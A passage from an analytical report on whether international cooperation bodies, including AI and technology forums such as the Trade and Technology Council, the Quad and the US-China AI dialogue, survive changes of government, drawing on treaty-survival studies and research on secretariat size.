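The first term, h_0(t), is a baseline that all agreements of the same age share. The second scales that baseline up or down according to the agreement's characteristics, x_i. These include whether it is a treaty, which president signed it, its subject, the partner country and how easily the president could pass legislation in the Senate. If the β for treaties is negative, a treaty is less likely to end in any given year than an otherwise identical executive agreement.

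In every version of Nyarko's model, treaties were less likely to end than executive agreements, and the difference was statistically significant. Nyarko illustrates its size with a typical defence agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency. The main estimates of the probability that it would end by 2012 are 15% if it is a treaty and 50% if it is an executive agreement.

Nyarko describes 0.15 for the treaty and 0.5 for the executive agreement as probabilities, but they appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up each year's risk and are somewhat higher than the true probabilities. A cumulative hazard H converts to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), which gives 14% for the treaty and 39% for the executive agreement. These match the 0.14 and 0.4 that Nyarko reports from the survival curves. The gap is still large, as the treaty was about 30% as likely to end in any given year (0.15/0.5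 = 0.3).

Agreements that rest on the president's authority alone might explain the gap if they are especially short-lived. The list does not identify them, but older counts put them at 5 to 6% of the total. Nyarko therefore removed the shortest-lived agreements, up to a tenth of the total, and still found a substantial difference.

### Do governments save treaties for what they mean to keep?

Nyarko leans towards the explanation that a treaty signals commitment. Winning a Senate vote takes time and concessions, so partners can infer that a president who seeks one is serious. If this explanation is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the Senate is hardest to win over. The gap was slightly wider when the president's position in the Senate was weak, with treaties at about 27% of the hazard of executive agreements, compared with about 31% when it was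 strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to pass a treaty.

The rival explanation is that governments choose treaties for matters they already expect to keep caring about. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, points out that Nyarko's analysis leaves out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on sales of surplus farm goods, changing the quantities each time to suit the market. Under Nyarko's method such a series looks like repeated failure, although the cooperation continued throughout. Among 76 agreements with US participation, drawn from a random sample of UN-registered agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were far more likely than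 treaties to have a fixed term.

Some long-lived treaties may also require very little of their members. Koremenos argues that the United States accepted deeper commitments in the Cold War coffee agreements, which expired, than in the convention against racial discrimination, which is still in force.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, doubts that the list measures reliability. An agreement can drop off the list because the partner withdrew or because the two sides replaced it with a better one. The signalling explanation also depends on foreign governments caring which US procedure a president uses. Swaine examined three cases that its supporters cite. In two, both arms control treaties with Moscow, US senators had demanded the treaty form. In the third, the Philippines did want a US Senate vote on the future of American bases there, but the US government resisted.

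The two explanations lead to different advice. If the Senate vote itself makes agreements last, governments that want durable cooperation on technology should seek treaties. If governments mostly use treaties for commitments they would have kept anyway, a treaty on AI testing would add much less, because their interest could fade just as quickly with one. Nyarko's controls for president, subject and partner make the second explanation less likely to account for the whole gap, but they cannot rule it out, because two agreements on the same subject with the same country can still differ in how long the parties meant to keep them.

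The study has a more basic limitation for technology bodies, because an agreement stays on the State Department's list whether or not anyone uses it, so the list can't be used to identify stalled bodies. Swaine calls the unused agreements "zombie pacts". If the Trade and Technology Council had been founded by treaty, it could have become just as inactive after April 2024 and still have counted as a survivor. Many of the trade organisations that Gray coded as zombies had founding treaties. Nyarko's results are good evidence that treaties take longer to end formally, but little evidence that governments keep working under them.

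### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 connected with it. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that the reason was that they ran counter to US interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The order followed a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to and supported, and every treaty it was party to.

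The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) has the full list of withdrawals. Several of the bodies listed deal with technology or research, and their legal foundations range from a joint declaration to a treaty. Five examples, including the UN's climate treaty, show this range.

| Body | Subject | Founded on |
| --- | --- | --- |
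| Freedom Online Coalition | Human rights on the internet | Joint declaration, 2011 |
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Helping countries improve their cybersecurity | Joint declaration, 2015 |
| European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats | Disinformation, cyberattacks and similar pressure | Memorandum of understanding, 2017 |
| Science and Technology Center in Ukraine | Civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists | Binding agreement, 1993 |
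| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Climate policy | Treaty with US Senate consent, 1992 |

A binding legal basis evidently did not keep a body off the list. Subject seems to have mattered more, since about a third of the listed bodies outside the UN deal with climate, energy or the environment. The list omits the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates telecoms standards, which both rest on treaties. It also omits the Global Partnership on AI, which does not. Trump's reviewers left both treaty bodies and informal bodies alone when they had no objection to the work, or none yet, since the order says Trump's review of further findings was still under way.

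The Trade and Technology Council is not on the list either, but for a different reason. It had already stalled, so there was little left to withdraw from. The list is a poor guide to whether informal bodies survive more or less often than formal ones, because a government can drop an informal body without an order, and that exit will not be counted.

Legal form affected how the United States could leave. Under the climate convention, a withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives written notice. For UN entities, the order defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to those entities to the extent permitted by law". Some of them, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, are offices within the UN with no separate membership to resign, so US officials could only stop taking part. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) judged the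 practical effect of the order hard to measure, partly because the administration was already disengaging from at least some of the bodies before the formal exit.

### What happens to the body that loses a member

Formal withdrawals are rare. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* counts 387 up to 2022, by 127 countries from 90 organisations (17% of all international organisations). A country left an organisation in only 2% of country-years since 1914. In another 101 cases, an organisation suspended a member, most often after a coup or some other break with democracy. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) analyses all 488 withdrawals and suspensions, and concludes that governments often leave to push for changes in the organisation and that many later return.

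The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and came back in 2023. Its third withdrawal is due to take effect on 31 December 2026.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, uses hazard models similar to Nyarko's to examine how withdrawals affected the survival of organisations, rather than agreements, from 1815 to 2014. One member's exit could leave an organisation's lifespan unchanged, while the exit of several raised the risk that it would die. Contrary to what might be expected, the exit of a regional hegemon, the dominant state in its part of the world, could prompt the remaining members to reform the organisation or bring departed members back.

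The finding that several exits are dangerous comes from a working paper and should count as tentative, because the published article is more cautious. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt any general link between exits and an organisation's death, and think that even several exits may not lead to it. They reason that an average member is not critical to survival, and that a government often leaves because it wants something different from the rest, who may then find it easier to agree. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, fits this more optimistic view, since exits and threats to leave often led members to strengthen the institution.

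These results apply poorly to bodies with very few members. Both members of a bilateral body are essential, because it can stall if either leaves or becomes inactive, and no group remains to band together after one leaves. Minilateral bodies fall between bilateral and larger ones, depending on what each member contributes. If one government supplies most of the money, or most of the companies whose AI systems the body exists to test, losing it matters far more than losing an average member. The studies also count formal exits, so they cannot show what happens when a powerful member formally remains but sends nobody, which is the more likely course for a government that has lost interest.

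### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments can test this approach with the one binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also provides for a conference of the parties, which would be a technology cooperation body based on a treaty.

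That body does not exist until the convention enters into force. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, this takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union had ratified on 15 May 2026. A month later Albania became the 21st signatory. The Dutch government's official table of the treaty's status, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, includes Albania's signature but gives no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention was still not in force in mid-2026, 21 months after it opened for signature. Canada and Japan had signed in February 2025, but the table showed no ratification for either.

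A successor government has very little to undo when a treaty has been signed but not ratified. The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States on the day it opened for signature, less than five months before Trump took office. While ratification is pending, signatories should not act to defeat a treaty's purpose, but they do not have to carry it out. A president who dislikes the convention can simply not send it to the Senate.

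After ratification, a party can denounce the convention at any time, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. A government could therefore leave in about four months, much less time than most signatories have taken to join. The main protection against a change of government would come from the national laws that parties pass to carry out the convention, since a new government would have to repeal those separately.

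The treaty's slow start does not prove that it will fail, since two years is an ordinary delay when several parliaments must give approval, and the EU's ratification brings in a large market at once. But elections continue while governments wait for the remaining ratifications, and any new government can let the matter drop before it is legally bound.

### The case for easy exit

Governments that want cooperation to last may still have reason not to seek a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal's reasons for choosing informal bodies suggest that a body that is hard to leave may have fewer members or never start. Comparing the lifespan of a joint statement with that of a treaty is unfair if no treaty was on offer.

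In the United States, a binding treaty is often not possible. According to Bradley and colleagues, President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about 5. Joe Biden had sent three in total by the end of 2022. They also think the United States would probably have stayed out of the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris emissions pledge if either had been binding, because Obama could not have won the necessary consent from Congress.

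Partner countries face the same obstacle. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Bradley and colleagues that many foreign agencies can sign only non-binding arrangements themselves. Binding ones have to go higher up in their governments, which "can take years". In Colombia, the official said, a binding arrangement effectively takes an act of the legislature. That process is too slow for a safety institute that wants to compare test results with a foreign counterpart next month.

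Informal agreements can also be a first step towards binding ones. The US Justice Department's competition lawyers tend to use memoranda with countries where the relationship is new, and one of them described non-binding agreements as "trust-building exercises" that might later lead to a binding one. The Defense Department concludes a binding agreement on matters such as liability and property rights, then adds non-binding annexes for particular projects. Under this arrangement, a new government could cancel a project without reopening the main agreement, and a later government could start a new project without going back to the legislature.

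A dormant informal body is also easier to restart. Any future US president and Commission president could call a seventh meeting of the Trade and Technology Council without asking a legislature. Returning to a treaty can be harder. Biden was able to bring the United States back into the Paris agreement within 30 days of taking office because Obama had joined without a Senate vote. The Senate did vote on the 1992 climate convention, and lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin on the basis of that vote or would need a new one.

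The Quad, an informal group of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, lapsed and was later revived without any treaty to withdraw from or ratify. Its officials first met in 2007. Its main sponsor, the Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe, resigned that September, and in early 2008 Australia's new Labor government said it would not propose another round. The four governments revived the group in November 2017, after Abe had returned to office and the officials had gone ten years without a meeting.

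## Whether the new government wants the same thing

The Quad was just as informal when it lapsed in 2008 as when it came back in 2017, so its legal form cannot explain either event. The difference was whether the four governments wanted it. Political scientists have a theory about when new leaders change course, and have tested it on a century of alliances, UN votes, sanctions and trade.

### Leaders and their supporters

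Every leader needs the backing of some part of the population, whether that is half the voters or a few dozen army officers. A prime minister who takes over from a colleague in the same party usually depends on the same people, and has little reason to drop an agreement they wanted. If a new leader has different supporters, none of them may care about the agreement, or some may want to end it.

Democracy should weaken this effect. In *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, an interview about a book written with Ashley Leeds, Mattes (2023) gives two reasons. Democratic leaders need large coalitions, so successive leaders are likely to share many supporters. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also slow them down. When Rodrigo Duterte became president of the Philippines, he announced a turn away from the United States and towards China, but it never fully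 happened, partly because Philippine officials treated the American alliance as routine.

The coalition argument can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose leaders drew their supporters at random. If each needed half the population, about half of the second leader's supporters would also have backed the first. If each needed only 5%, as in an oligarchy, about one in twenty would. Real supporters are not drawn at random, however. Suppose a hundred voters elect one party by 51 to 49, and at the next election two of them switch, so the other party wins by the same margin. The new leader shares two of 51 supporters with the old one, or 4%, which is no better than in the oligarchy. Continuity then depends on those two voters, whom both parties have to court because they decide who wins. Mattes worries that under polarisation such voters disappear, and that new governments start undoing whatever the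 other side did, even when none of their own supporters gain from it.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested the theory on bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They examined whether an ally broke the alliance before its scheduled end after a new leader came to power with support from different domestic interests than the last one. In non-democracies, such a change was associated with early endings. Democracies do break alliances, but a change in the leader's supporters had no effect on the probability that they would.

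Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) applied the same idea to the UN General Assembly in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, measuring how far each country's voting shifted from one year to the next. Voting shifted more when a new leader had different supporters from the previous leader, and democracies were again steadier. The General Assembly is a useful second test because nearly every state votes there, whereas alliances mostly involve powerful states.

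*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) added sanctions and trade, with data now covering 1919 to 2018 for all countries with more than half a million people. Sanctions fitted the theory, but only after Leeds and Mattes excluded the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions whoever is president. Trade did not fit, because democracies were also more likely to change their trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over.

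Alliances are a poor match for technology bodies in one respect, since many are treaties that a legislature has approved, while most technology bodies rest on a joint statement. UN votes are a closer match, because the executive decides them alone and they bind nobody. Democracies were steadier in these votes too, which suggests that the steadiness does not depend on treaties. The issue a body deals with may matter more. Mattes singles out trade as an issue with obvious winners and losers at home, and chip subsidies, steel tariffs and rules for online platforms also have them. If the pattern carries over, technology cooperation on security should usually survive a change in the government's supporters, but cooperation on commercial issues should be at risk.

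An alliance counts as surviving until someone ends it, so these results, like Nyarko's on treaties, provide little evidence of whether the allies still do anything together. The theory also cannot explain why some bodies that include the United States stalled after January 2025 and others did not, since all of them faced the same change in the US government's supporters.

### The Quad

Support for the Quad began to fade before any opposition party took office. China sent formal protests to all four governments before the group's first meeting, in Manila in May 2007. In July the defence minister in John Howard's conservative Australian government suggested limiting the group to trade and culture. Yasuo Fukuda succeeded Shinzo Abe as Japan's prime minister in September. He came from the same party and depended on much the same supporters, but he wanted better relations with Beijing and did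 not push for another meeting.

In February 2008, Kevin Rudd's new Labor government in Australia announced at a joint appearance with the Chinese foreign minister that it would not take part in another round of the Quad. The Quad had not met for nine months by then. Japan's new prime minister, who came from the same party as his predecessor, had already let it drift, although Rudd's government usually gets the blame for ending it. Under the theory, a change of leader within the same party should be harmless.

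The Quad was revived in November 2017 under Donald Trump and has since continued through several changes of governing party. Joe Biden took office in January 2021 and held the first summit of the four leaders, online, within two months. Labor returned to power in Australia in May 2022, and Anthony Albanese joined the other Quad leaders in Tokyo the day after he was sworn in.

Albanese's decision suggests that a party's aims can change a lot without a change in its supporters. The same party, with broadly the same voters, had declined to continue in 2008. The difference was Australia's relationship with China, which had put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020.

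When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Marco Rubio met the other three Quad foreign ministers on his first day as secretary of state. The Trade and Technology Council, which was just as informal, had no such meeting. However, India did not host the Quad leaders' summit planned for 2025, a year in which Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%. The leaders next met in Manila on 17 November 2026, 26 months after Biden hosted the previous summit. IANS's *Quad leaders set for Manila meeting today* (2026) noted that it was the first of Trump's current term.

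The Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026) gives a fair picture of the Quad's condition. The four countries announced closer cooperation on cybersecurity and a project to share information from maritime surveillance. Their patrol aircraft are due to fly together in 2027, in the first such exercise under the Quad's name. Australia will extend its work on undersea cables to electricity. The leaders also endorsed an "accelerator", which their foreign ministers had announced in Atlanta, to fund and coordinate access to trusted AI across the region. The text uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and a footnote explains that in the other three countries the term means artificial intelligence.

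Much of this has yet to happen, so it is better evidence of intent than of output. Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026) reported that analysts welcomed the focus on security but found US signals mixed. Still, ministers stayed involved in the group, and the new US government could fill the agenda with subjects it cared about. Under Biden, the Quad had also worked on vaccines, climate and cancer.

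### AUKUS

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I, its larger part, will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers joint work on advanced technology, including AI, quantum technology and hypersonic weapons.

Scott Morrison, the Australian prime minister who signed up to AUKUS, lost office eight months later. His successor, Anthony Albanese, inherited a plan that his Labor party had backed within a day of its announcement, with conditions such as no nuclear weapons. In March 2023 Albanese, Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak agreed that Australia would buy at least three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, then build a new class with Britain. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024. Keir Starmer's government commissioned its own review, kept the programme, and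 in July 2025 signed a fifty-year treaty with Australia on building the submarines.

The United States was the harder case. In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of AUKUS under its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, who had publicly argued that the US Navy might need the submarines itself. Australia had already begun paying the $3 billion it had promised for American shipyards. In October Trump told Albanese that the sale would go ahead, and in December the Pentagon said it had finished the review and would continue with AUKUS.

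By the end of 2025, all three members had changed their governing party since the announcement, and all three had kept the programme. It helped that a Democratic president and two conservative prime ministers had launched it together, because the party that later took power in each country could find a like-minded party among the founders.

Pillar II of AUKUS has faced less political difficulty than Pillar I but has also produced less. None of the new governments tried to cancel it, but defence analysts often complain that it has too many projects and too little money. The same three governments, with the same rival in mind, have done much more for Pillar I, which has a budget.

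### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords are a short set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond. Signatories promise to share scientific data, help astronauts in distress and avoid interfering with each other's activities by coordinating them. The Accords are not binding, but they build on the binding Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States and seven other countries signed them in October 2020, in the last months of Trump's first term.

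The Artemis Accords began under Trump, and Biden had officials recruit more signatories. Nine countries had signed when Biden took office, and 52 had signed by the end of his term. Finland joined the day after Trump's second inauguration, and Senegal became the 56th signatory in July 2025. Brazil is in some ways a better test than the United States. It signed under Jair Bolsonaro in June 2021 and did not withdraw after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who opposed Bolsonaro on most issues, took office in January 2023.

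Staying in the Accords costs Brazil almost nothing, though. Koremenos raised the same difficulty about long-lived treaties that require little of their members. The expensive side of lunar cooperation has been less secure. In May 2025 the White House proposed cancelling Gateway, a space station near the Moon for which Europe, Japan and Canada were building parts. Congress voted $2.6 billion for it two months later. Unlike the Accords, the station came to depend on US budget decisions for its survival.

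### The US-China dialogue on AI

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and a senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The US officials raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese officials complained about US restrictions. No second round followed in Biden's remaining eight months, although the two presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As with the Trade and Technology Council, the meetings had stopped before the government changed.

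The subject came up again in September 2026, this time between economic officials. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for AI concerns on the Sunday before Xi's state visit to Washington, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the launch of an AI dialogue among the results. The dialogue, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would cover the risks and benefits of AI, with a separate channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

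It seems unclear whether the September exchange continues the Geneva dialogue. The Chinese state broadcaster reported that China's commerce ministry had called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out Geneva. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the presidents' talks said the two sides could "continue" a dialogue, which may refer to Geneva or only to the talks of the previous weekend. Either way, the sponsors are new and come from the economic ministries, and the two meetings were 28 months apart.

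Both governments said the next round would be in November; Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave that month in its first announcement. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?"), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators on what should come up. The two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US-China AI dialogue: what should come next?") still described the round as due that month. There appears to be no public record of it taking place by early December.

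Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As he described it, this goes further than the nuclear commitment of 2024. The meeting came three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described it as warm but said it left the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

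For now the dialogue depends on the two leaders wanting to meet. It has no treaty or staff to keep it going if the next US president does not want to.

### What the survivors share

Listing what the surviving bodies have in common would mean reasoning backwards from the outcome. The table also includes the Trade and Technology Council for comparison.

| Body | Common rival | Defence ministries involved | Contracts | Who started it in the US | After January 2025 |
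| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quad | China | Partly | No | George W. Bush; revived under Trump | Ministers met at once, leaders after 22 months |
| AUKUS | China | Yes | Yes | Biden | Reviewed and kept |
| Artemis Accords | China and Russia | No | No | Trump | Kept, with new signatories |
| Trade and Technology Council | Russia; for the US also China | No | No | Biden | Stalled |
| US-China AI dialogue | None | No | No | Biden | Idle, then relaunched in 2026 |

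The most common explanation for why some bodies survive a change of government is that their members share a rival. This fits the top three rows of the table but not the council, which stalled even though its members shared a rival in Russia. It also doesn't fit the AI dialogue, which resumed even though its two members are each other's rival. The Quad is a poor fit too, because China was already a rival in 2007, but Fukuda and Rudd did not see it as a reason to keep the group going.

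Governments decide who their rivals are, and a change in their supporters can change that decision. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, a 2018 article, found that a shift in the coalition behind a leader is a basic cause of rivalries ending. DiLorenzo and Rooney examined whether outside conditions keep new leaders from changing policy. According to a summary from Old Dominion University, the effect of a change of leader on UN voting persisted across a wide range of international conditions. A UN vote commits a government to little, so this is weaker evidence about submarines, but it does not suggest that outside threats reliably keep new governments from changing course.

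Defence ministries and contracts explain why AUKUS survived, but they explain little about the other bodies. The column on who started each body fits surprisingly well, because Trump kept the two that his first administration had launched or revived. AUKUS is the exception, since he kept it too, and it brought money to American shipyards. With five bodies and five columns, though, one could find a rule to fit almost any outcome, so a rule chosen this way deserves little weight.

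The trade exception deserves somewhat more trust because Leeds and Mattes published it in February 2022, almost three years before Trump returned. It fits these cases reasonably well. The council dealt with subsidies, steel and the rules for American platforms, which divide interests at home, and it stalled. AUKUS and the Quad, which deal mostly with security, continued. So did the Artemis Accords, which few voters have an opinion about. The weak step is sorting bodies into "trade" and "security", which is easier when the result is known. The council's export control work was security by any definition, and it stalled too.

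Mattes also made forecasts in the September 2023 interview, which are a fairer test than anything done after the 2024 election. Mattes expected a good deal of continuity on China whoever won. That has held for the two security groups and for chip restrictions, although four presidential meetings in one year would be a sharp change of tone. Mattes also expected continuity on trade, because both parties were competing for the same working-class voters. Trump's 2025 tariffs on the EU broke with that, so on trade the general finding in the data was more accurate than Mattes's forecast.

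### Aims or design?

Explaining everything by what governments want can also be circular, because we usually infer what a government wants from what it does. If our only evidence that Trump wanted AUKUS is that he kept it, then saying he kept it because he wanted it explains nothing. Avoiding this requires evidence of the government's aims from before the decision.

The evidence from AUKUS points the other way, and it makes a good case that design matters more than aims. The programme survived a review led by a known sceptic. In December 2023, Congress had passed a law authorising the sale of three submarines and easing export licensing for the two partners. A binding agreement on sharing naval nuclear technology had entered into force three days before Trump's inauguration, and Australia was paying in instalments. To withdraw, the US government would have had to give up the money, disappoint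 the shipyards and explain itself to members of Congress who had voted for the sale. Neither the council nor the first US-China dialogue had such obstacles to withdrawal.

However, the Quad and the Trade and Technology Council had nearly the same design. Both rested on joint statements and had no staff of their own. The Quad's ministers met the day after Trump's inauguration, while the council never met again. Legal and financial locks cannot explain that difference, and a loose agenda is not enough to explain it either. The Quad's loose agenda may have let Trump's officials replace climate and vaccines with minerals and patrol aircraft, but the council's agenda was also loose, and Trump's officials ignored the European offer to revamp it.

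My reading of the cases can't be strictly tested, so the most I can defend is that aims and design play different roles. A new government's aims seem to decide which bodies it wants to end or simply forgets, while a body's design decides how hard it is to act on those aims. The two are easy to confuse in AUKUS because the president ended up supporting the programme, so its protections were never tested.

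Partners may not find out until later whether a new government wants the same thing. A 2023 US law requires the president to certify to Congress, about nine months before each submarine transfer to Australia, that giving up the submarine will not weaken the US Navy's undersea forces. Australia expects the first one in the early 2030s, so the decision will probably fall to the winner of the 2028 presidential election.

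## Staff, money and a permanent home

When the three US co-chairs of the Trade and Technology Council left office in January 2025, the council had no employees who could write to their successors. A permanent secretariat can do this because its paid staff work for the body itself and stay when member governments change.

### What the staff do when ministers change

When a new science minister takes office and the previous minister's advisers leave, there may be nobody in the ministry who cares much about an international body the country belongs to. If the body has a secretariat, its staff can still invite the country to the next meeting. They also have the record of past decisions and know which fees the country has paid and which officials did the work. If the new minister has different priorities, the staff can draft a programme to match and present it to all the members. The Trade and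 Technology Council had nobody neutral to do this, so the offer to "revamp" it came from Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner for the EU, one of its two sides.

Most secretariats are small and do little more than prepare meetings, translate and give legal advice. Larger ones also have policy divisions. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, describe several ways a larger staff can keep an organisation going. Governments hesitate to scrap something they have spent years building, which helped NATO after the Cold War. Staff can find compromises that the members would miss, as EU officials have done in treaty negotiations. They can also find new work for the organisation. Before the 2008 financial crisis many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness, but its staff were central to giving it a new role.

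Staff can look for new money too. When the US government announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more and stayed open. Self-interest gives staff a reason to do this. Debre and Dijkstra cite the political economist Susan Strange, who thought international officials would fight for their organisations because they had generous pensions to lose.

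A secretariat, however, cannot make a government take part. UNESCO's staff led the response to the budget crisis that began when the United States stopped paying in 2011, but the country still left in 2018.

### Which organisations last

*What kills international organisations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2006, each with a written charter, at least three member states and some administration of its own. By 2016, 216 of them (39%) had ended because their founding treaties had expired, because their members had dissolved, merged or replaced them, or because they had gone unused for ten years or more. Disuse accounts for a little over a fifth of these endings and is the only route that begins with a stall.

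Endings of intergovernmental organisations peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, with smaller peaks around the First World War and the end of the Cold War, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that outside shocks are a leading immediate cause. Organisations with many members were less likely to end, and security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as scientific and standard-setting bodies. The risk was highest in an organisation's first thirty years and levelled off at around fifty. Organisations with members from all over the world outlasted regional ones. One plausible reason is that a crisis in one region leaves members elsewhere who still want the work done.

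In a similar case, Germany withdrew from the conventions behind four river commissions on 14 November 1936, under the Nazi government that had taken power in 1933. Nobody officially dissolved the commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube, but they never met again. The Rhine Commission, which dates from 1815, still operates. The other three came out of the peace settlement after the First World War, so the case fits the finding on age.

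Debre and Dijkstra studied a smaller set of organisations in more detail. They drew a sample of 150 from a list of 534, chosen to represent different subjects and regions and to include prominent organisations such as the UN and NATO. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organisation. The main explanatory variable was whether an organisation had more than 50 permanent staff, about the median. Debre and Dijkstra also coded how flexible the founding treaties were and how much authority they gave the organisation, and controlled for wars between members, falling national income, how democratic the members were and how differently they voted at the UN.

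Staff size was the only one of these that clearly predicted whether an organisation died. Exit clauses, amendment procedures and vague mandates made no difference, though governments often negotiate them with great care. Only four organisations with large secretariats died. Three of them, the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, ended after an upheaval on the scale of a world war or the collapse of communism. The fourth was a technology body, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. Debre and Dijkstra attribute its end to a fast-changing field and competition from UNESCO.

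The Cox model that Nyarko also used for treaties gives the size of the effect. In the estimate for 1945 to 2014, the β for a large secretariat is −2.22, which multiplies the yearly hazard by e^(−2.22), or about 0.11. In the estimate that goes back to 1815, β is −1.46 and the multiplier is about 0.23. If 60% of organisations with small secretariats last thirty years, the share for those with large ones is 0.6 raised to the power of the multiplier, or about 95% with the first estimate and 89% with the second.

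These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the first estimate is 0.86, so the multiplier could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.59, and at 0.59 the share would be only 74%. Debre and Dijkstra also found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. If they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the literature, they coded the organisation as small, so a large but badly documented organisation that died would have counted in favour of the theory.

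Governments may also pay for large secretariats in the organisations they already value most. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this, claim only that staff size and survival are correlated, and leave the cause to later research.

Gray's study of seventy trade organisations, described in the first chapter, measured how active they were rather than whether they survived. It linked vitality to the quality of an organisation's staff and to their freedom to make policy without members directing every step. This suggests that a dozen capable officials with some freedom to act could do more for an organisation than sixty who only arrange meetings.

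| Study | Covers | Counts as the end | Goes with survival or activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 organisations, 1815–2016 | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or long disuse | Many members, technical subject, age |
| Debre and Dijkstra | 150 organisations, 1815–2014 | Death, with mergers and replacements counted separately | More than 50 staff |
| Gray | 70 trade organisations, 1948–2013 | Inactivity, or weak trade among members | Able staff with freedom to act |

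### Why the answers differ

Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect of membership even in the versions of their model that left staff out. Organisations with many members can usually afford more employees, so membership could stand in for staff in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, which did not count staff, but this is probably not the main reason the two studies differ.

Differences in method probably matter more. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's basic analysis treats an organisation that merged with another as ended, while Debre and Dijkstra analyse death and replacement separately. They found that replacement had different causes from death. Organisations with little authority, and those whose members disagreed more at the UN, were more likely to be replaced, and staff size made no clear difference. Debre and Dijkstra also had only 36 deaths to analyse, compared with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 216 endings,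 so they could easily have missed a real but moderate effect of membership. They recorded membership every year, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used the last recorded number, which will be low for an organisation that members had been leaving for years.

Debre and Dijkstra did not test the finding about technical subjects in their smaller study. They sorted organisations by subject to draw their sample, but in the analysis they distinguished only single-task organisations from general-purpose ones.

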